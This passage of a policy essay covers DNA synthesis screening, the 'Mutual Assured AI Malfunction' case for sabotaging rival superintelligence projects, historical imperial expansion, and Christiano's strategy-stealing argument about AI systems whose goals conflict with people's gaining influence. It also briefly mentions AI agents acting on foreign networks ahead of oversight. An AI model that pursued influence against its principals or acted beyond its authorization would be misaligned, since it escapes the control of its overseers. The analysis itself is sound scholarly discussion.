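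The new U.S. policy requires suppliers to screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA), verify their customers and report suspicious orders, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026). The National Institute of Standards and Technology will test the screening software and try to fool the suppliers. New benchtop machines, which make DNA in a customer's own laboratory, must refuse any job that approved software has not authorized. A researcher who buys from an unapproved supplier can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

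The new policy still applies only to people who take federal money, and an estimated 25 percent of American research on human pathogens is done without it. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that Esvelt and other specialists welcomed the policy but pointed out several gaps. The policy doesn't cover the many benchtop machines already in use, and NIST may not get enough money to do its part. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy applies only inside the United States and that people can alter pathogens without ordering synthetic DNA. She also wants more spending on vaccines and hospitals, which would help whatever the source of an outbreak.

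Two bills in Congress would go further. The Senate bill would require screening by every company that sells to American customers, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA companies signed an open letter supporting a legal requirement, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The DNA companies have a commercial motive as well as a public one, since those that screen now have to compete with companies that save money by not screening.

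### Sabotaging rival AI projects

DNA screening is aimed at thousands of possible attackers, most of them unknown, while *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) concerns a few powerful states. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the world through superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* explains that a rival that kept control of such a system could threaten everyone else's security, while one that lost control would endanger itself as well as others. Other states would therefore have reason to stop the project before it succeeded. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff "Mutual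 Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In Bostrom's scheme, the standoff is a response to a type 2a vulnerability that relies on sabotage instead of the global government he thinks would be needed.

The plan requires a state to reach far into other countries without their consent. Satellites can photograph a data center and detect its waste heat, but they can't reveal how capable the model inside is becoming. To learn that, a state needs informants or access to the developer's network. To intervene, it might corrupt the software, cut the power or bomb the building. Buchanan's cybersecurity dilemma applies here too, since access gained for spying may also be used for sabotage.

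Critics, including analysts at the RAND Corporation, doubt that the comparison with nuclear weapons holds. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an obvious attack, whereas a saboteur has to act first, based on an estimate of what a rival's project might become. The saboteur could underestimate the project and act too late, or overestimate it and attack an ordinary business.

Earlier attempts to stop weapons programs this way had mixed results. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq then began a larger and more secret nuclear program. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. Iran replaced them and later installed many more.

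Accidents could also look like sabotage. If China had openly promised to disable American computers, American officials might have taken longer to rule out an attack after the November 2026 outages.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into a permanent advantage. In their view, states will threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, and the useful task is to make those threats stable enough to deter rivals without actual attacks.

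The prediction that great powers will use sabotage may well be right, but it doesn't give a restrained actor a reason to join in. Most such actors couldn't disable a well-defended American or Chinese project, and a failed attempt would make them a target. They would do better to offer inspectors, or a neutral place to compare evidence, if the powers agreed to let outsiders check their data centers. Inspections could supply, with the host's consent, some of the information that spies would otherwise steal.

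### Treaties, trade conditions and force

| Way of extending coverage | Whom it reaches | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | States that join and comply | States that refuse or cheat |
| Trade conditions | Foreign companies that want access to the market | Companies that sell only elsewhere |
| Force | In principle, anyone weaker | Strong states, and people who hide |

Treaties fit restraint best because each government agrees to what happens on its territory. But they are slow, and the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors more than 50 years after countries signed it. In 2004 the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which obliges every country to keep biological, chemical and nuclear weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. Many poorer countries lack the laws or staff to comply, and a restrained actor could build on this duty by funding both, without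 sending anyone into a country uninvited.

Trade conditions can work faster. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, think American rules on market access could spread DNA screening worldwide without a treaty, because foreign companies want American customers. The effect depends largely on which orders the rules cover. Rules that cover only DNA sold to Americans would let foreign companies keep selling unscreened DNA to everyone else, and a pathogen made with it could still reach the United States. Requiring companies to screen all their orders to keep their American customers would extend screening much further, but the United States would then be regulating sales between foreigners.

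Checking imports is a home measure, but using market access to change what a company does for its other customers is a mild form of influence, since the company can walk away. A restrained actor could reasonably accept it if its own companies followed the same rule. The actor can also screen everything its companies export, which protects people abroad, and anyone they might infect, without requiring any foreign government to change its policy. Only a large market can put much pressure on foreign suppliers, so small countries would have to adopt a common standard.

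Treaties and trade conditions work well together. Barrett has long cited the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging chemicals, which restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out. The more countries joined, the more the others lost by refusing, and by 2009 every UN member had ratified it. A treaty on DNA screening could restrict sales of synthesis machines and their ingredients in the same way. Holdouts might learn to make their own, though that would take time and skill.

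Of the three, only force could work against a government determined to refuse, but it creates its own risk. In the 10,000-actor example, perfect coverage would remove a yearly risk of 1 percent. If imposing it by force had a 2 percent chance each year of starting an equally disastrous war, the world would be worse off. Even if a country is weak, occupying it to inspect its laboratories would give its people new reasons to want a weapon.

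A restrained actor could therefore support treaties and most trade conditions, but not force. It would still face some danger from places these measures didn't cover, which it could reduce with vaccines, respirators and clean air in its own territory. Bostrom's worst case assumes that such defenses fail and that one release could kill billions. If someone showed that ordinary people could get such a weapon, even a committed pacifist state might decide that restraint was too dangerous. It would then need evidence that using force would help it find the people who had the weapon. They would be difficult to find if they needed only a small laboratory.

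## Whether a polity that stops expanding can stop reaching outward

Of the cases so far, only the American demand for Greenland involved taking territory. British governments in the early nineteenth century mostly didn't want more territory, yet the area they ruled kept growing. If watching and acting abroad tend to lead to ruling, a restrained actor has to worry about gaining territory it didn't want, as well as about the drawbacks of each measure.

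### The turbulent frontier

The historian John Galbraith argued in *The “Turbulent Frontier” as a Factor in British Expansion* (1960) that disorder on its borders helped expand the British Empire. London had little interest in new colonies because the businessmen who increasingly shaped British policy thought colonies should pay their own way. But a governor in India, Malaya or southern Africa had to manage a disorderly border. He could restore order by taking over the land beyond it, which gave him a new border with new disorder on the far side. The essays in Long (1995), *The Man on the spot*, develop Galbraith's point that officials at the edge of the empire expanded it even when policymakers at home opposed the expense.

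Parliament had tried to prevent this by law. A 1784 act called conquest in India "repugnant to the wish, the honour, and policy of this nation" and barred the governor-general from starting a war without permission from London unless an enemy had attacked or was preparing to. Lord Wellesley, who became governor-general in 1798, conquered Mysore the next year, citing its ruler's dealings with France, and then took much more territory. In 1805 London replaced him with Lord Cornwallis, who was supposed to stop the expansion but died within three months of arriving.

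The political scientist Nicholas Anderson tested Galbraith's idea in *Inadvertent Expansion*, using territorial gains by great powers since 1816. Of the 251 gains he could classify, people on the spot made 55, or 22 percent, without authorization from their capital. Britain accounts for 20 of these, more than any other country. Where the territory had a telegraph station, 8 percent of gains were unauthorized, compared with 38 percent where it had none. The gap was still 23 percentage points after Anderson allowed for the date, the distance and other factors. Shortly before a British agent in southern Africa started a war with the Zulus, the colonial secretary complained that he could not "really control him without a telegraph".

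Governments usually kept what their agents had taken. Anderson says this was because they had already spent money and lives on it, the public sided with the agents, and withdrawal looked dishonorable. They were more willing to give land back if keeping it might mean war with a serious opponent. Russia returned the Ili region to China in 1881 after occupying it for almost ten years. Britain gave up land in southern Africa in 1835, partly because the public was appalled at how its forces had treated the Xhosa, but it annexed Xhosa land again 12 years later.

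Anderson counted only successful gains because failed attempts leave few records, so his figures don't measure how often an agent tried to expand and the capital refused. They do show that Galbraith's explanation is limited, since the capital had approved the expansion in almost four out of five cases.

### Expansion that suits people at home

In *Myths of Empire* (1991), the political scientist Jack Snyder explains why governments at home approve expansion. He argues that the belief in security through expansion is usually a myth that serves the people who promote it. A few groups gain a great deal from a new colony, base or fleet, while the cost is spread thinly over everyone else. These groups support one another's projects and present them all as necessary for national safety, and some eventually come to believe it.

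Germany before 1914 is one of Snyder's main examples. Heavy industry and the navy wanted a battle fleet, which antagonized Britain. Landowners wanted tariffs on imported grain, which antagonized Russia. Few Germans would have chosen to make enemies of both countries, but these groups could stay in coalition only if each got its way.

Snyder's argument is limited because a shipbuilder who profits from a fleet may still be right that the country needs one. Self-interest is a reason to check a claim about security, but it does not disprove it. Better evidence that the claim is a myth is that its supporters keep repeating it after expansion has made the country less safe, as German expansionists did while their neighbors formed an alliance against them.

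### Did Rome expand in self-defense?

Historians have argued for more than a century about whether Rome expanded mainly to protect itself. The encyclopedia article *Defensive imperialism* traces the view that it did to Theodor Mommsen in the nineteenth century. Supporters of this view point out that Rome was often slow to act and reluctant to annex conquered territory. Harris argued the opposite in *War and imperialism in Republican Rome, 327-70 B.C* (1979), because Roman aristocrats needed military glory to advance, citizens profited from plunder and land, and the republic was at war almost every year.

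In *Fear, greed and glory*, Rich finds both views one-sided. If Roman society had needed a steady supply of war, its military activity should have been fairly constant, but it wasn't. Commanders celebrated 39 triumphs, or victory processions, between 200 and 167 BC, a little more than one a year. From 166 to 91 BC the rate fell by almost half. Many consuls in those later years seem to have spent their term in northern Italy without fighting, although the unconquered Alps were close by.

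Other facts are hard to reconcile with the older view. In 146 BC Rome destroyed Carthage, 55 years after taking nearly all its warships. The ancient historian Polybius wrote that Rome went to war in Dalmatia in 156 BC partly for fear that a long peace would make Italians soft.

Arthur Eckstein argues in *Mediterranean Anarchy, Interstate War, and the Rise of Rome* (2006) that the other states of the region were about as warlike as Rome and that no authority stood above them. If so, Rome's aggression needs less explanation than its success. This is the least encouraging account for a restrained actor, because a Rome that stayed at home might have been conquered.

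| Explanation | Main cause of expansion | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|---|
| Galbraith | Officials at the frontier | They act without orders, and do so less once the capital can supervise them |
| Snyder | Groups at home that profit | They keep making the security argument after expansion has made the state less safe |
| Harris | A society that rewards war | Wars continue whether or not there is a threat |
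| The older view of Rome | Fear of particular enemies | Expansion slows when those enemies are weak |
| Eckstein | Competition without a higher authority | Neighbors behave the same way, and states that hold back lose their independence |

Several of these can be true of one empire at different times, and they lead to different remedies. Better supervision would have restrained Wellesley, but it would have done nothing about the German naval lobby, whose members were already in the capital.

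Rome's dealings with the Greek kingdoms suggest that a state can exert power beyond its borders for a long time without ruling there. For decades Rome relied mostly on embassies to deal with these kingdoms. When the Seleucid kingdom in Syria built warships and kept elephants in breach of a treaty, a Roman embassy had the ships burned and the elephants lamed. Someone murdered the head of the embassy, and Rome did not retaliate.

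An actor can dominate its neighbors without annexing them. *The Imperialism of Free Trade* (Gallagher and Robinson, 1953) argues that nineteenth-century Britain expanded as much through "informal empire" as by acquiring colonies. A restrained actor therefore can't prove its restraint just by showing that its borders haven't changed.

Modern reach doesn't always grow either. The sterile-fly barrier stopped at the Darién Gap and later suffered from a lack of money. It was easy to supervise, and few people at home profited from extending it. Cyber operations look more like Galbraith's frontier, because an operator or an AI agent can act on a foreign network before anyone in the capital has read a report. Fast communications therefore no longer guarantee control, and they never fully did. The last great-power case in Anderson's data is Japan's conquest of Manchuria in 1931 and 1932, when the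 army had modern communications but ignored the government. Anderson cites estimates that about one in five attempts at conquest since 1950, mostly by smaller states, may have lacked civilian orders.

### Copying a rival's strategy

A future polity could avoid the turbulent frontier by founding no settlements and sending out no governors, but it would still have to live alongside others that kept expanding. In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed the strategy-stealing assumption, which suggests when living alongside them might be safe.

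The name comes from game theory. In tic-tac-toe, the second player can't have a strategy that always wins. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy too, since an extra mark never hurts.

Christiano applied the idea to AI systems whose goals conflict with people's. Suppose such systems control 1 percent of the world's resources, and people with equally capable AI control the other 99 percent. Whatever the systems do to gain influence over the distant future, people can do something similar on a larger scale, so people should end up with about 99 percent of the influence. Christiano meant this as an approximation and discussed ways it could fail. For instance, people who care less about the distant future will invest less in it and lose ground.

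A restrained actor may be able to copy a rival that settles other star systems, but it has decided not to. If it starts with 99 percent of all resources and stays the same size while the rival doubles every year, the rival overtakes it in less than seven years. If the rival needs a century to double, the restrained actor has more than 600 years. It can still copy everything else the rival does, such as its research and its more efficient use of energy from its own sun.

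In *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists*, Wei Dai uses a small game to show that strategy-stealing can fail even for an actor willing to copy anything. Player A gets 3 points for winning, 2 if B wins and nothing if both lose. B gets 3 points for winning and nothing otherwise. A moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives A a 60 percent chance of winning and otherwise makes both lose. If A passes, B has the same choices. If both pass, each has an even chance of winning.

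B would press, because a 60 percent chance of 3 points is worth 1.8 and passing is worth only 1.5. So if A passes, it can expect 60 percent of 2 points, or 1.2. Pressing first is worth 1.8 to A, and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders, even though the button works equally well for both players. A loses because it would rather live in B's world than risk destroying both, and B doesn't feel the same way about A's.

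Many restrained actors would have preferences like A's. But in the game, a modest defense could be enough to keep B from attacking. If A could cut the button's chance of success for B from 60 to 45 percent, B would do better to pass. A could then pass too and expect 2.5 points, more than it gets by surrendering. A doesn't need to threaten B or match its strength to do this.

### Whether growth favors the attacker

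Some writers on AI argue that the least scrupulous actors will grow first, because decent people will hesitate to turn the moon into factories or upset the balance of power. They add that releasing enough energy to destroy something is easier than building something to withstand it. Critics reply that defenders can grow too, and that a huge buildup is hard to hide.

The first reply doesn't help an actor that refuses to grow. The second is more useful, at least within one solar system, as long as others can respond in time.

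*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models invasions and searches for software flaws in which attacker and defender both invest more. In these models, the added investment helps the attacker at first, while the defense still has gaps to exploit, but later helps the defender, who then has enough resources to close them.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each find 10 at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender hasn't found. On average, the defender will have found one of the attacker's ten.

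| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows, on average |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 25 | 19 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 75 | 19 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

AI makes searching easier, which moves both sides down the table. If both sides use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which Garfinkel and Dafoe show would help the defender further. But their model assumes that the program gains no new flaws and that a flaw is harmless once the defender finds it. If defenders patched only one in eight of the flaws they found, the same share as were patched after Anthropic reported flaws to open-source maintainers, the attacker's advantage would grow with each row of the table, and about 88 usable flaws would remain after both sides had found all 100.

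The invasion model is more encouraging for a restrained actor. Suppose an attacker can strike at any of ten points on a frontier, needs more than twice the defender's strength at a point to break through, and can fit at most one unit of troops there. If each side has two units, the attacker can concentrate its troops, and the equivalent of 1.2 units gets through. If each side has five, nothing gets through. Those five defending units would hold the frontier against an attacker of any size, because the attacker still couldn't fit more than one unit at any point.

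A polity that stops expanding doesn't have to keep up with a growing rival. It needs only enough force to cover its own frontier, which is shorter because it didn't expand. This argument depends heavily on a limit to how much force an attacker can concentrate. An attacker can keep adding missiles against a single city, for example, and Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that the pattern they describe applies to missile defense. Nobody knows whether defending a star system would be more like holding a frontier or protecting a city.

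Partly reducing attackers' advantage may not help. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, a later paper that Dafoe co-wrote, presents a model in which states do worst when attackers have a moderate advantage, because states then need large forces to deter one another and any wars that break out are large. When attackers have a strong advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and less damaging.

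### Warning across light-years

The warning a restrained civilization would get of an attack from space depends on the attacker's distance and speed. Light from an attacker's launch takes D years to cross D light-years. An attacker traveling at a fraction b of the speed of light takes D/b years. The warning time is at most the difference, D(1/b − 1) years.

| Attacker's speed, as a share of light speed | 1 light-year away | 4.2 light-years (the nearest star) | 100 light-years |
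|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 years | 38 years | 900 years |
| 50% | 1 year | 4.2 years | 100 years |
| 90% | 41 days | 170 days | 11 years |
| 99% | 4 days | 15 days | 1 year |

These are upper limits, because someone has to notice the light and recognize it as an attack, and a launch may look the same whether the ship carries settlers or bombs.

An outpost closer to the attacker would give no more warning than a telescope at home, because its report can't travel faster than light. Suppose the attacker is one light-year from home and the outpost is directly between them, a quarter of a light-year from home. Light from the launch reaches the outpost after nine months, and the outpost's message takes another three months to get home. A telescope at home would see the launch at the same moment the message arrived.

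An outpost can still help if the telescope at home isn't sensitive enough. Suppose the telescope can detect a ship only within a hundredth of a light-year. If the ship travels at a tenth of light speed, that leaves about 33 days of warning, compared with nine years if the ship were detected a full light-year away. Detecting it at that distance from home would take 10,000 times the light-collecting area, because brightness falls with the square of distance. This would be expensive, but a civilization could reach that area by combining many smaller telescopes around its own star.

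An outpost could also try to stop an attacker, but this would bring back Galbraith's problem in an extreme form. In 1850 a Russian official on the Amur River had to wait at least five months for an answer to any question he sent to the capital. An outpost one light-year away would have to wait two years. Anyone who armed it would have to let it decide when to fire, and would learn about a mistake a year later.

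### Limits that an actor can set on itself

The safest outpost for a restrained actor would therefore be one that can only watch. It would have no weapons, settlers or factory, and no engine once it was in place, since a fast enough probe is itself a weapon. This limit has to be in the equipment and not just in the instructions, because distance would make an equipment limit harder to reverse. If the government changed its mind, weapons traveling at a tenth of light speed would take ten years to reach an outpost one light-year away, while new software would take only one year.

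Antarctica is the closest existing example of countries keeping a presence in a territory without ruling it. Under the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, countries run research stations there without gaining any claim to the land. The treaty bans military bases and lets the main parties inspect one another's stations at any time. It survived the Falklands War of 1982, although Britain and Argentina claim overlapping parts of the continent. The war was a weak test of the treaty, because neither side had much to gain from fighting in Antarctica.

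Shared sensors reassure rivals because everyone sees the same information. The Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992, let more than 30 countries, including the United States and Russia, fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory and share the photographs. The United States left in 2020, accusing Russia of violating it, and Russia left in 2021, shortly before it invaded Ukraine. Its members therefore lost the arrangement when they most needed reassurance, although satellites already provided much of the same information.

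Governments can also put an end date on reach, as Germany's intelligence reform does. Someone must then make the case for it again, but the people who benefit from the reach will usually be ready to do so. They may also avoid the deadline by redefining what they are doing. An American law of 1973 requires presidents to withdraw forces from hostilities within 60 days unless Congress approves. In 2011 the Obama administration kept bombing Libya after the deadline, arguing that the operation didn't count as "hostilities".

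Outside inspection is harder to evade in that way, because the government doesn't judge its own conduct. Inspectors couldn't visit a distant outpost often, but a worried neighbor could install its own instrument before launch and receive the same data.

### Would the limits hold in a crisis?

The British act of 1784 failed because of its exception for self-defense. A rule against aggression almost has to include one, but Wellesley was the person best placed to say that an enemy was preparing to attack. Japan's emergency exception for disabling servers has a similar weakness, since the officers who want to act also decide whether there is time to ask for approval first.

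It would help to let someone who gains nothing from expansion decide whether to operate abroad. In 95 BC a Roman consul asked for a triumph after defeating some raiders, and his fellow consul vetoed it because the victory was too small. Rich thinks rivalry of this kind held back Roman expansion, because aristocrats didn't want their competitors to win glory. A restrained actor could give a veto over operations abroad to its opposition party, or to the countries where they would take place. A veto can also delay an urgent response, so this works best where warning times are long.

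Anderson's history suggests that fear of other states restrained governments more reliably than their own rules did. This is a problem for a future polity with no equals, because nobody could punish it for breaking its promises. A world government that ran Bostrom's preventive policing would have the same problem. It would also have less need to reach outward, but its leaders might disagree after a scare.

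Limits built into the equipment would probably last longest. A frightened legislature can repeal a law in an afternoon, but it would need years to turn a distant telescope into a weapon. Those years would give its neighbors time to object and its own leaders time to find out whether the danger was real. This protection is much weaker for cyber units on Earth, which may be able to switch from watching to attacking within minutes.
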